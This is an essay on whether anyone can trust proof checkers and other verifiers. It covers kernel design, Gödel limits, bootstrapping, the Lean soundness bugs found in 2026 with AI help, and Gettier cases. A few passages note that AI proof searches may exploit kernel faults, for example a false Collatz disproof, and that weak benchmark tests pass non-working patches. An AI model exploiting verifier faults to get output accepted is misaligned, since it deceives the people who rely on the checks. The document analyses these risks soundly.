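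The general argument is ancient. Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic writing around 200 AD, held that anyone who tries to justify a claim must keep giving new grounds for ever, argue in a circle, or stop at an assumption. He concluded that we should suspend judgement. People who build verifiers have tried something like all three options. They have added checkers for their checkers, used checkers to verify themselves, and made the last checker small enough for a person to read.

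### Adding another checker

Linux lets users load small programs into the core of the operating system, and a component called the eBPF verifier first checks whether each one is safe. Researchers built a second tool, Agni, which translates part of the verifier's source code into logical formulas and checks whether that part is sound. According to *Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier*, Agni found 27 previously unknown bugs in 16 versions of Linux.

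Anyone who relies on Agni must trust its translation and the solver that decides the formulas. Someone could write a checker for those too, but that checker would also need checking, and so on without end. Agni was still useful, because believing a bug report takes less trust than believing a clean result. A programmer can see the mistake in the faulty code without trusting Agni. If Agni had found no bugs, the programmer would have had to trust that it hadn't missed any.

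### Stopping at a small kernel

Robin Milner's first proof assistant, Stanford LCF (1972), stored every proof in full, and long proofs filled the computer's addressable memory of little more than one megabyte. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) describes how Milner avoided this in the next version, Edinburgh LCF, which kept the theorems and threw the proofs away, as a lecturer with a small blackboard rubs out the early steps.

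Milner then had to make sure that nothing could become a theorem without a proof. He defined a data type for theorems, and only the axioms and a few functions, one for each rule of inference, could create data of this type. One such function takes the theorems "if A then B" and A, and returns the theorem B. It stops with an error if given anything that doesn't fit. Paulson (2017), in *Computational Logic*, notes that users' own code for finding proofs cannot compromise correctness, which is also true of Lean's tactics. *50 years of proof assistants* quotes the Edinburgh team as writing that this security "releases us from the need to preserve whole proofs".

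The drawback is that a sceptic has no stored proof to check. The *de Bruijn criterion*, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, addresses this by requiring the proof assistant to store the complete low-level proof, so that a small independent program can check it. Sceptics who distrust everyone else's software can write that program themselves. The proof assistants Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean both work this way. *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes Lean's small trusted kernel together with users' ability to export proofs and check them independently.

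Robert Pollack's *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998) separates the question of what a formal statement means from the question of whether a file really contains a derivation of it. To believe a machine's answer to the second question, a reader needs to trust only a simple checker, not the large, complicated program that found the proof. The kernel of HOL Light, a proof assistant in the LCF tradition, has about 400 lines, which a competent programmer can read in an afternoon.

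This weakens Sextus's complaint about stopping points. He objected to stopping at a bare assumption, and a person who has read and understood 400 lines of code isn't merely assuming that they are right. But she has read only the source code of one component. The *trusted base*, meaning everything that must work correctly for the verdict to be right, also contains:

- the logic, whose axioms and rules must not lead to a contradiction
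- the compiler that turns the kernel's source code into machine instructions
- the runtime system that manages its memory, and any libraries it uses, such as one for arithmetic with very large numbers
- the operating system and the processor
- the software that displays the theorem or passes the proof from one program to another.

Lean's strictest recommended check uses a tool called comparator. It builds the untrusted proof in an isolated sandbox, has the kernel replay the proof outside it, and then compares the proved theorem with a trusted copy of the statement. The Lean Language Reference says that a user must still trust Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator's own code, the sandbox and the copy of the statement. Some proofs also rely on the kernel accepting the result of a calculation done by compiled code. For these, the user must also trust Lean's compiler and every library routine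 that replaces a mathematical definition with faster code.

Hardware can behave in ways that no proof about software covers. Coopersmith (2026) points out in a message to a security mailing list that formal proofs gave no defence against Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws disclosed in 2018, because processors did things that people's models of them left out. Those flaws let programs read secret data but did not cause wrong calculations, so they were a bigger problem for verified operating systems than for theorems. The Pentium's division fault was more relevant to mathematics because it did produce wrong results.

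In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how a dishonest compiler can insert a hidden fault into a particular program and copy the code that does this into every new version of itself. Its makers can then delete that code from the compiler's source, and someone who reads every line of both programs' source code will find nothing. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a person who runs it through tools that others built.

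An accidental fault is unlikely to make a kernel accept one particular false theorem and leave everything else working. The danger comes from deliberate deceit, and in 2022 Paulson thought that designing proof assistants against it "smacks of paranoia". That was a reasonable view when nearly all formal proofs came from people who wanted them to be right. The Lean Language Reference now classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. An AI that keeps trying until the kernel accepts its proof may find a fault without intending to deceive anyone.

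### What a checker can prove about itself

Instead of reading the kernel, one could prove that it is correct and have a proof assistant check the proof. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) seems to rule this out. It applies to any formal system that contains enough arithmetic and whose rules a computer could follow. If such a system is *consistent*, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation, it cannot prove its own consistency.

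Gödel's proof starts from a sentence G, which amounts to "this system does not prove G". A consistent system cannot prove G. The system can also reproduce this reasoning, so it proves "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it would then prove G, which is impossible.

A sceptic wouldn't gain much from a system's proof of its own consistency, even if one existed, because in standard logic an inconsistent system proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent.

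Gödel's theorem rules out less than people often think. A kernel may fail because its rules are inconsistent or because its program doesn't follow them. The theorem doesn't rule out a proof that the program follows the rules, or a proof in another system that the rules are consistent, provided that the other system is stronger in the right way.

In *Towards Self-Verification of HOL Light* (2006), John Harrison described HOL Light's kernel inside HOL Light and proved that every theorem it can derive is true. To stay within the limit set by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, he proved this in two versions. In the first, he removed the axiom that an infinite set exists from the system under study; in the second, he kept that axiom but gave the system doing the proof an extra axiom that supplies a much larger infinite set. His description left out the rules for making new definitions, and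 he wrote it to resemble the real code but did not derive it from that code.

Candle, which Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues presented in 2022, closes much of this gap. It is a copy of HOL Light with a proof, extending down to the machine code, that every theorem the running program exports is valid in higher-order logic, the logic HOL Light uses. Nobody has to trust a compiler, and Thompson's trick could work only in the tools that checked the proof. Those tools include another proof assistant, HOL4, so its kernel must still be trusted, along with the processor and some assumptions about sets.

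Lean has a similar project. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro 2024) presents a checker for Lean written in Lean, so that people can prove things about the checker in Lean itself. It can check all of Mathlib and takes 20 to 50 per cent longer than the official kernel. When the paper was written, the proof that the checker is correct had only begun. Carneiro had earlier shown that an older version of Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory is consistent with any finite number of certain very large sets added. Lean has since been extended, so this result no longer applies directly.

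In the paper, Carneiro also reports a mistake in his earlier proof that every expression in Lean has essentially one type. The proof assigned expressions to numbered levels and needed a substitution to stay at the higher of two levels, but it can end up at their sum. He now lists the result as a conjecture. The consistency proof still holds because it can use a different argument, but the correctness of the checker depends on some form of the conjecture.

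The mistake shows why self-verification can provide evidence even though it is circular. An attempt to prove a program correct normally fails where the program is wrong. A fault in HOL4 could let through a false proof about Candle only if the proof happened to use that fault. Because the attempt could have failed, its success is some evidence. It wouldn't satisfy Sextus, since anyone who doubts everything about HOL4 will also doubt a proof about Candle that HOL4 has checked.

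### Accurate, trusted and as capable as a person

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) turns Gödel's argument into a limit on AI systems. Under its strict definitions, a system is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer, though it may answer "don't know". It is *trusted* if people assume it is accurate, for whatever reason. It has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving each problem that a person can solve with a proof. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can have all three properties.

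In the simplest case, a system A always stops and checks whether other programs always stop. A program P runs A on P itself, then runs forever if A outputs "always stops" and stops at once if A outputs anything else. If A is accurate, it can't output "always stops", because P would then run forever. So P stops, and A must output "don't know", since "doesn't always stop" would also be false. A person who assumes that A is accurate can use this reasoning to prove that P stops, which A cannot do.

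The person's proof assumes that A is accurate, and she may be wrong about that. Panigrahy and Sharan say that their result doesn't depend on how well founded the trust is. They also distinguish it from the claim, associated with the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, that human minds can do what no machine can. A second machine that assumes A's accuracy could give the same proof, but there would then be a program that the second machine cannot judge. The result therefore resembles Harrison's need for a stronger system and leads back to an endless regress. A version of the result also holds for systems whose stated probabilities match how often they are right.

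This matters little to the number theorist. A proof checker need not solve every problem that people can solve, so it can be accurate and trusted without contradiction. The theorem limits what the checker can certify but is no reason to doubt the proofs the checker has accepted.

### Why a verifier cannot supply its own track record

Most users have no proof that their verifier is correct, but they have a long list of its verdicts. In *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000), Jonathan Vogel explained why such a list can be worthless as evidence that the verifier is reliable. In his example, Roxanne has never checked whether her car's petrol gauge works. Each time it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full and infers that the gauge was right. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this reasoning *bootstrapping*.

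A user might count 1,000 theorems as true because a verifier accepted them, then credit the verifier with a perfect record. Any verifier, reliable or not, would score 1,000 out of 1,000 when checked against its own verdicts, so the record is no evidence that it is reliable.

Bootstrapping is especially awkward for reliabilists. If the gauge works, each of Roxanne's beliefs about the tank came from a reliable process, so a simple reliabilist must count them as knowledge. Her reasoning from there looks sound, yet nobody would say she has found out whether her gauge works. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the same problem affects any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable, because such a theory makes knowledge of reliability too easy to get. But if people must first know that the source is reliable, the regress starts again.

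William Alston already examined arguments of this kind in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). Someone who defends eyesight by pointing to its record of success has to use her eyes to establish that record. Her argument isn't circular in the ordinary sense, because "eyesight is reliable" isn't one of its premises, but she has to rely on that claim to accept the premises. Alston thought the argument could still justify its conclusion if eyesight is in fact reliable. He also saw that a believer in crystal balls could defend them in the same way, so the argument can't help anyone decide which sources to trust.

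People can often check a verifier without relying on it, which they can't do with eyesight as a whole. Roxanne could check her fuel gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank, and a person can check a short proof by hand and compare her answer with the kernel's. She then relies on her own reasoning, which she can't check without using it, but people already relied on their reasoning before there were computers.

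### When only the instrument can give the answer

Sometimes there is no independent way to check an instrument. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space, using large aluminium cylinders. Other groups built detectors and saw nothing. The sociologist Harry Collins studied the dispute and, in *Changing Order* (1985), called the problem the *experimenter's regress*. Physicists needed a good detector to find out whether gravitational waves of that strength reach the Earth. To know whether a detector was good, they had to see whether it gave the right result, which depended on whether the waves were there. Collins argued that experiments alone could not resolve this circularity and that the physicists settled the matter partly by social means, such as judging each other's competence.

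Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, objected that Weber's critics had good reasons. They had put artificial pulses of known energy into the detectors, and their method of analysis picked up these pulses better than Weber's did. They had also found mistakes in his data analysis. Collins's side could answer that real waves might not resemble the artificial pulses, as Weber said at the time. Calibration therefore moves the doubt from the detector to whether the artificial pulses resemble real waves, and this doubt is usually smaller and easier to discuss.

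A learned judge that grades proofs of open problems is in much the same position as Weber's detector. Developers can calibrate it on problems with known answers, but they have to assume that the hard cases resemble these problems. People can discover that a proof checker is broken without using another instrument, which they could not do with any detector of gravitational waves. Everyone agrees that 0 = 1 is false, so a kernel that accepts a proof of it is broken. In 2026 several people and several AI models found such proofs.

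### The soundness errors of 2026

A *soundness error* is a fault that lets a proof checker accept a proof of something false. Developers found such errors long before AI could help. Coq's public list of critical bugs goes back to version 8.0, and one edition opens with bugs that nobody had yet fixed. Lean 3, by contrast, went through its entire history without a reported soundness error in its kernel, according to Carneiro. Its successor, Lean 4, did not keep up that record, and in the summer of 2026 Lean's developers repaired eight soundness errors within a month:

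| Repair released | What failed | Who found it | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | The kernel missed stray variables in one kind of definition | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator unaffected |
| 28 July | The kernel left certain unused parameters unchecked | Ramana Kumar, with AI help | Comparator affected |
| 10 August | The module system, which organises code into files, had a fault | Not named | Comparator unaffected |
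| 10 August | The kernel failed to recognise some descriptions of propositions | Not named | Comparator affected |
| 10 August | A user's names could clash with names that the kernel creates | Not named | Comparator unaffected |
| 21 August | The answer to a comparison depended on earlier comparisons | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | The independent kernel nanoda caught it |
| 21 August | The kernel skipped a safeguard for terms it could not classify | Selsam, with internal models | Nanoda had the same fault |
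| 21 August | A counter overflowed and corrupted memory | Selsam, with internal models | Kernels without Lean's runtime unaffected |

At least five of the eight discoveries thus involved AI. The count excludes a further repair in August, of what the developers called a "possible" soundness issue. It includes each error only once, although Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 repeat both July errors and those for version 4.34.0, from September, repeat the three that Selsam reported.

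How serious these errors are depends on who wrote the proof. Hulin's error required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. Lean's developers play it down in the notes for version 4.32.1 because a program in that position already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. Kumar's error was more serious because it worked even against the strictest recommended check, as the developers acknowledge in the notes for version 4.32.2. He had used it in a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The three errors from late August also needed deliberately constructed input. The developers say that they matter for proofs from untrusted sources but not for people who only check their own code.

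Kumar published his disproof on 25 July, and on 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it to the developers. They pushed a fix one hour later and released it the same day, according to their *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, which skybrian quotes. They describe the error as a fault in the implementation, not in Lean's theory. Lean4Lean had the same fault because Carneiro ported its treatment of the relevant data types from the official implementation. A finished correctness proof for Lean4Lean should have exposed it.

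Carneiro wrote in 2024 that Lean 4's kernel had gained three features for speed, and that soundness errors were introduced during that work. The features were arithmetic with very large numbers, nested data types and a direct way to take parts out of a structure. At least two of the eight errors in 2026 concerned nested data types, and one concerned taking parts out of structures. Each feature makes the kernel more useful but also larger, which weakens the argument for stopping the regress at the kernel.

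Careful reading of the kernel would not have revealed the overflowing counter, which was in Lean's runtime system. Nor would it have revealed the bugs in older versions of GMP, an outside library for large numbers. According to Lean's notes for version 4.33.1, those bugs could make Lean accept wrong results in rare cases, and some Linux releases of Lean used an affected version. The developers now require a newer version of GMP and limit the size of the numbers the kernel handles.

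Rocq had errors in the same period. On 24 August, three entries for it appeared in the public register of software vulnerabilities. The security site OffSeq lists them as *CVE-2026-72703* (2026), *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) and *CVE-2026-72714* (2026). Each has a severity of 6.8 out of 10, or "medium", and OffSeq reports no known attacks using any of them. By 21 November, OffSeq listed a repaired version for only one. Red Hat (2026) describes an error also reported on 24 August, probably one of the three. Rocq lets users switch off one of its consistency checks for part of a file. When that part ended, Rocq showed the check as switched on again, but the kernel still skipped it and could accept a proof of a contradiction.

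A "medium" score may reassure a security officer more than it should a mathematician. The scores are moderate partly because an attacker needs local access and some action by the user, but all three entries have the highest rating for damage to the integrity of results.

Other proof assistants have had soundness errors too. Commenting on the Collatz affair, Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recalls those found in Isabelle and adds that "for all I know, a new and monstrous bug will be discovered tomorrow". Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the July repair, suggested that errors were turning up together because AI models had become good enough to find them. If he is right, the scarcity of reported errors before 2026 was weaker evidence for the kernels' soundness than it seemed, because few people had been looking so hard.

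### Grounds for trust without proof of infallibility

A sceptic could say that the events of the summer of 2026 proved him right. Mathematicians who trusted Lean in June were trusting a program that could accept false theorems, and nobody can promise that there isn't a ninth error. If justification requires a guarantee that the verifier never errs, those mathematicians weren't justified, and neither is the number theorist now.

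But requiring a guarantee would rule out justified belief in any long proof, including one that she or a referee had read. The sceptic needs this requirement to make the regress endless, since any guarantee would have to come from something already guaranteed. If step 2 of his argument requires only good grounds, she can accept it and give some. People can read the kernel's code, and its verdicts on short proofs agree with what people work out by hand. The known faults needed unusual input to trigger them, and people now search for more by trying to break the kernel. Any of these grounds might mislead her, but they do not all depend on the same thing.

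The sceptic may reply that they all depend on human eyes and human reasoning, which nobody can check from outside. This is Alston's circle, which is inescapable. But it gives no reason to prefer a proof on paper, because someone reading a long proof relies on her own reasoning at every line, including when the proof is much longer than the few hundred or few thousand lines of a kernel.

A known error in a checker takes away the right to trust it until somebody deals with the error, as Burge said of faulty computers. This is fairly easy with formal proofs, because the files still exist and anyone can run them again through a repaired kernel. Redoing ten years of a careless referee's reports would take much longer.

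The remaining worry about the Riemann proof is that Claude's search might have run into an undiscovered fault in the verifier. A fault that yields a contradiction can usually yield any theorem in a few more lines, so a system that had found one would be unlikely to need 17 million. The proof's length is therefore some evidence against such a shortcut, but not against a fault that affected a single unusual construction deep inside an otherwise valid argument.

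The regress is harder to answer when the verifier is a learned judge. Inspecting its code cannot end the regress, and its track record is only as reliable as the labels used to score it. Where only other learned judges can supply those labels, the sceptic's argument applies almost in full.

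## Checked and true by luck: Gettier-style cases

Suppose a reader has good grounds for trusting a verifier, the verifier passes a claim, and the claim is true. She then has a justified true belief, which the traditional analysis counts as knowledge. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) convinced most philosophers that knowledge requires something more.

### Gettier's argument and a recipe for more cases

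Gettier assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false. He also assumed that if she is justified in believing P, sees that Q follows from P and believes Q for that reason, then she is justified in believing Q.

In one of Gettier's examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that whoever gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, but he doesn't know either fact. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but it isn't knowledge, because his reasons concern Jones's coins rather than his own, which make the belief true.

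Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, found the same pattern in all such examples, a piece of bad luck that a piece of good luck cancels. A source that is normally trustworthy misled Smith, and he turned out to be right anyway. She made this into a recipe:

1. Start with a belief that is justified well enough for knowledge but happens to be false.
2. Add a fact that makes the belief true and has nothing to do with the justification.

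In Zagzebski's example, Mary sees a man in her husband's usual chair, in dim light, and believes that her husband is in the living room. The man is her husband's brother, who looks like him and who she thinks is in Australia. But her husband is sitting on the other side of the room, where she can't see him, so her belief is true. One can build a similar case against any account of knowledge that adds a further condition to true belief, as long as a belief can meet that condition and still be false.

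A verifier with a false-accept rate above zero will sometimes pass a false claim, and a reader with good grounds for trusting the verifier will then have the justified false belief that step 1 needs. Step 2 is harder in mathematics. As Barton (2021) points out in *Mathematical Gettier Cases and Their Implications*, a false mathematical statement could not have been true, so no added fact will make it true. But one can change the claim instead of the facts, by keeping the fault that let the false claim through and giving the verifier a true claim that passes because of the same fault.

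Gettier-style cases can arise even with a flawless kernel, because a reader can mistake which claim was checked and believe a different one that happens to be true. Such cases would be impossible only if a pass guaranteed the truth of whatever the reader came to believe.

### Four lucky readers

(a) *The verifier is broken.* In an invented case, a programmer runs the tests on a new payroll program. A change made the night before causes the test runner to print "all tests passed" whatever happens. Her belief that the program works is true, because the program is correct, and justified, because the runner has worked for years. Bertrand Russell described someone in the same position, who looks at a stopped clock at a moment when it shows the right time.

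Something close to this has happened with a SWE-bench test meant to check that a patch converts a password into text. The test also passed patches that did no conversion, so an engineer who trusted it and concluded that a good patch did the conversion would have been right by luck.

(b) *The artefact states something else.* Another invented case is the author who left out the factor of 2 throughout when she wrote in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. Her claim is true, but Lean checked a different one. A reader of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper is in a similar position if they believe one of its bounds because Lean accepted a different bound, and the written bound is true.

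(c) *Two errors cancel.* In an invented trial, patients on a new drug end with an average blood pressure of 130, and patients on a placebo with 140. The two groups' labels are swapped in the data file. The script should subtract the drug group's average from the placebo group's, but its author reversed the subtraction. The script therefore computes 140 − 130 and reports, correctly, that the drug lowers blood pressure by 10.

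George Berkeley accused users of calculus of something like this in *The Analyst* (1734). To find the tangent to a parabola, they treated a tiny piece of the curve as straight and dropped a tiny squared term from an equation. Berkeley showed that the two errors were equal and opposite. He wrote that they arrived, by a double mistake, "though not at Science, yet at Truth".

(d) *The reader could easily have used a faulty version.* Alvin Goldman popularized the example of a driver in a region full of fake barns, painted fronts that look real from the road. In Zagzebski's version, there are three fakes for every real barn. The driver happens to look at a real one and thinks, "That's a fine barn." Similarly, a university server might hold four copies of a proof checker that look exactly alike, three of which accept anything. A mathematician happens to open the fourth, which works perfectly, and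 it accepts her proof.

The mathematician is invented, but some Linux releases of Lean in 2026 did include a faulty library for large numbers. The fault affected only rare calculations, so those copies would still have checked almost any proof correctly. Someone who happened to avoid them was hardly lucky, unless her proof contained one of those calculations.

### Conditions that might exclude luck

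Philosophers have tried to add a condition to justified true belief that keeps Smith from counting as knowing. *The Analysis of Knowledge*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the main attempts.

The simplest condition, known as *no false lemmas*, is that the believer must not have inferred her belief from anything false. Smith fails it because he reasoned from "Jones will get the job". The programmer fails it if she reasons from the premise that the test runner worked, and so do the readers in the cases of the missing 2 and the trial if they reason similarly. But people often take in a green tick without reasoning at all, in which case they meet the condition. The mathematician with the good copy meets it whether or not she reasons, because nothing she relied on was false.

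Zagzebski gives an example in which all the evidence is true, but the belief is true only by luck. A patient has every symptom of a virus, and a blood test shows very high levels of antibodies to it, so his doctor concludes that he has the virus. In fact, an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies remain from an old infection. But the patient has also just caught the virus the doctor named, too recently for it to have had any effect. The blood test was accurate, but its result had no connection to the new infection that made the diagnosis true.

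Robert Nozick proposed a condition called *sensitivity* in 1981, which requires that the believer would not believe the claim if it were false. The programmer does not meet this condition, because the broken runner would have passed a bad program too. The trial's reader meets it, because if the drug had raised blood pressure, the two errors would still have cancelled and the script would have reported a rise.

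Sensitivity has strange consequences. Saul Kripke imagined that all the fake barns are green and all the real ones red. A driver looking at a real barn then has a sensitive belief that there is a red barn in front of him, since no fake could have produced it. But his belief that there is a barn isn't sensitive if a green fake might have stood there instead. If knowledge requires sensitivity, he knows that there is a red barn in front of him without knowing that there is a barn. Similarly, a programmer with an excellent test suite could know that her program works, but never that the suite hadn't wrongly passed a broken program, because if it had, she would still believe that it hadn't.

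Most philosophers who want a condition of this type now prefer *safety*, which Ernest Sosa proposed in 1999 and Duncan Pritchard developed. A belief is safe if it is true in all nearby possible worlds (ways things could easily have gone) in which the believer holds it. The programmer's belief is unsafe because she could easily have written a program with a mistake, and the runner would have passed that too.

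Safety does not rule out lucky beliefs in mathematics. The sum of two even numbers could not have been odd, so someone who believes it is always even could not easily have been wrong about that, even if she came to believe it by tossing a coin. Sensitivity has the same problem. It requires that she would not believe the theorem if it were false, but the theorem cannot be false, and on the usual account anything follows from an impossible supposition. *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths* (2011) argues that both conditions make knowledge of necessary truths trivial.

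A milder form of the problem affects empirical claims. Whether a drug lowers blood pressure depends on facts about the body that could not easily have been different. If the trial's script had contained only one of its errors, the reader would have falsely believed that the drug raises blood pressure. But that is a different belief from the one she holds, so her actual belief still counts as safe.

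The usual repair is to evaluate the method instead of the proposition. *Lucky Math* (2017) assesses a belief by how easily it could be false, given how the believer formed it. Suppose the author who dropped the 2s had wanted to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is odd, which is false. Odd numbers have the form 2a + 1. Without the 2s, her theorem would have been that if m = a + 1 and n = b + 1, then m + n = c + 1 for some c, and Lean would have accepted it with c = a + b + 1. Her method could easily have led her to a false belief, so her true belief about even numbers is unsafe after all.

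This repair depends on how one describes the method. The trial's method could be running this particular script on this file, which always gives the right sign, or running whatever this careless author writes, which often doesn't. Likewise, opening this copy of the proof checker is a safe method, but opening any copy on the server is not. Reliabilists face the same problem when they choose which cases count toward a track record. Pritchard judges safety relative to the basis of a belief and also requires that the belief come from an ability. *Pritchard’s Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024) argues that his version still fails for necessary truths and that the ability requirement doesn't help.

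Sosa later proposed that knowledge is apt belief, meaning belief that is true because of the believer's skill. This definition does not depend on what could easily have happened. He compares a believer to an archer, whose shot is *accurate* if it hits the target, *adroit* if it shows skill, and *apt* if it hits because of the skill. If one gust of wind blows a good shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. The trial's two errors are like the two gusts. The beliefs in the cases of the broken runner and the missing 2 are not apt either, because no skill in checking explains why they are true.

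The table shows whether each reader's belief meets each condition, assuming that the readers in (a), (b) and (c) reason from the premise that the check worked.

| Case | No false lemmas | Sensitivity | Safety of the belief | Safety of the method | Aptness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Broken test runner | No | No | No | No | No |
| (b) Missing 2 | No | Yes, trivially | Yes, trivially | No | No |
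| (c) Two reversals in the trial | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on how one describes the method | No |
| (d) Good copy among faulty ones | Yes | Yes, trivially | Yes, trivially | Depends on how one describes the method | Yes, for Sosa |

Sosa accepts that the driver in barn country knows there is a barn in front of him. To explain why this sounds wrong, he says the driver lacks what he calls *reflective knowledge*. This reasonably describes the mathematician too. Her proof is correct, a sound checker accepted it for the right reasons, and she lacks only the ability to tell her copy from the others. People who deny that she knows the theorem are probably thinking about what she will do tomorrow, when she may open a different copy.

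Machines raise a separate problem for aptness, because if the number theorist is right about the Riemann Hypothesis, the credit belongs mostly to Claude, Alpöge and the people who wrote the kernels. Jennifer Lackey raised the same objection using the example of a visitor to Chicago who learns the way by asking a stranger, though the stranger deserves most of the credit. Defenders of aptness can answer that choosing whom to ask also takes skill. By that reasoning, a reader who knows to check the list of axioms has a better claim to knowledge than one who trusts Lean's blue double tick, even when both are right.

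Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, applies Sosa's terms to an experiment with a language model. The model recommended ways to make programs run faster and explained each recommendation. For one program it advised vectorisation, which performs the same operation on several numbers at once, and predicted that the processor would wait less often for data from slow memory. The program did run faster, but for a different reason. Across these tests, about 72 per cent of the model's recommendations worked, but only 41 per cent of its explanations matched the measurements.

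Chacón Sartori calls such successes accurate but not apt, and compares them to Gettier's cases. But he also thinks the recommendations worked because the model had picked up sound rules of thumb in training, and success from sound rules is not luck. Someone who relied on the model's explanation to believe that vectorisation would help was lucky to be right, unlike someone who believed it because the model's recommendations usually work.

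### Lucky theorems in published mathematics

Barton argues that mathematicians work with a weaker standard of justification than having a proof from true axioms. Under that stricter standard, no justified belief could be true by luck, because valid steps from true axioms lead only to truths. He uses Silvia De Toffoli's term *simil-proof* for an argument that trained people could follow and check, that some have checked and accepted as a proof, and that broadly meets the standards of its field. Most simil-proofs are proofs, but some contain mistakes. An account of justification that allows for this is called *fallibilist*, and it leaves the gap between justification and truth that Zagzebski's recipe requires.

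Barton's main example is a real case. In 1992–93 Vladimir Voevodsky, who later won the Fields Medal, wrote a paper that became important in his part of geometry. Several groups studied it in seminars and used its results. Voevodsky did not discover that a key lemma was false as stated until 1999–2000, when Pierre Deligne took notes at his lectures and checked every step. Voevodsky, who wrote that the episode scared him, proved a weaker, more complicated lemma that was enough for all the applications and published the corrected argument in 2006.

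So for about six years, people had good reasons to believe true theorems whose proof rested on a false lemma. Other results have similar histories. Max Dehn published a proof of a lemma in topology in 1910, Hellmuth Kneser found a gap in the proof in 1929, and a correct proof came only in 1957. For more than a decade after 1879, mathematicians believed that Alfred Kempe had proved the four-colour theorem.

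Such luck spreads when mathematicians use *black box lemmas*, which are accepted results whose proofs they could not themselves defend. Someone who relied on Voevodsky's paper did nothing wrong by the profession's standards, and her own argument might have contained no mistake. A formal library reduces this danger because the kernel also checks the borrowed lemma's proof, but the borrower can still misread the lemma's statement.

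Barton explains why it is hard to find cases where a theorem is true but its proof is faulty. The theorem never leads to a contradiction, so nothing prompts anyone to look for the error. A false theorem, by contrast, sooner or later contradicts something. For example, a 1999 paper in set theory claimed a result that turned out to conflict with an established theorem, so experts knew the proof contained an error before they looked for it.

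A proof with no faulty steps can also reach a true conclusion by luck if it starts from a false axiom. Barton imagines that computer scientists get tired of trying to prove P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check, and adopt it as an axiom. From it they deduce that a certain program can't solve a certain problem quickly. They are right about that program, but the axiom is false, and a different program can solve the problem quickly. A kernel would accept their proof. The command that lists a proof's axioms would show that it relied on P ≠ NP, so a reader would know which assumption to doubt, but not whether that assumption is true.

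Barton thinks only three questions remain for proofs checked by a proof assistant: whether people wrote the problem down correctly, whether they are reading the output correctly, and whether the machine and program work. He treats computer malfunctions as an uninteresting source of luck with an obvious remedy, running the check on several machines. That would catch a faulty processor but not the soundness errors of 2026, because every machine that ran the same kernel had the same fault.

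He also suggests that nearly all research mathematics depends on luck to some degree, because proofs almost always have small gaps and their authors rarely understand everything they rely on. If every gap destroyed knowledge, hardly anybody would know any recent theorem. A better question is how much work a repair would take. An expert can fix a wrong sign in minutes, and it would be odd to say that nobody knew the theorem until she did. Voevodsky, by contrast, had to find a new lemma, with no guarantee that one existed.

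### Semantic laundering

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that many AI systems produce Gettier-like situations by design. An AI agent often calls on tools, such as a database or a calculator, and treats whatever they return as an observation, even when the tool is another language model. In one of their examples, an "expert" model returns a diagnosis of pneumonia with a confidence of 0.65. The diagnosis is only a hypothesis, but the system stores it as an observation and can then assert it without qualification.

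They define *semantic laundering* as follows. A proposition with weak support enters a tool or some other interface and comes out with strong status, although no step in between added a new observation or a new validated rule of inference. They then state a "theorem of inevitable self-licensing", which rests on three assumptions:

1. The system treats the agent's statements and the tools' outputs as the same type of proposition.
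2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
3. It decides how firmly to assert each proposition, and statements from language models may influence this decision.

To prove the theorem, Romanchuk and Bondar consider an agent that states a proposition, p₁, and sends it to a language model that the system presents as a tool. The model returns another proposition, p₂. By assumption 2, the system counts p₂ as an observation, and by assumption 3, p₂ helps to decide the status of p₁. Since both propositions are of the same type, Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that propositions are helping to assign their own status and that the justification is circular.

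Most of this restates the assumptions. A system that accepts every tool result as an observation will accept a language model's result as one. "Inevitable" is also too strong, because under assumption 3 a model's statements only *may* influence the decision. Nor does circularity follow. Two witnesses in court both give testimony, but one can support the other without circularity unless the second is merely repeating the first. To establish circularity, the proof relies on the claim that the same "epistemic process" produced p₁ and p₂, which is not among the assumptions and may be untrue when the two models differ. Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge that their result follows directly from its premises and holds only for systems that fit them.

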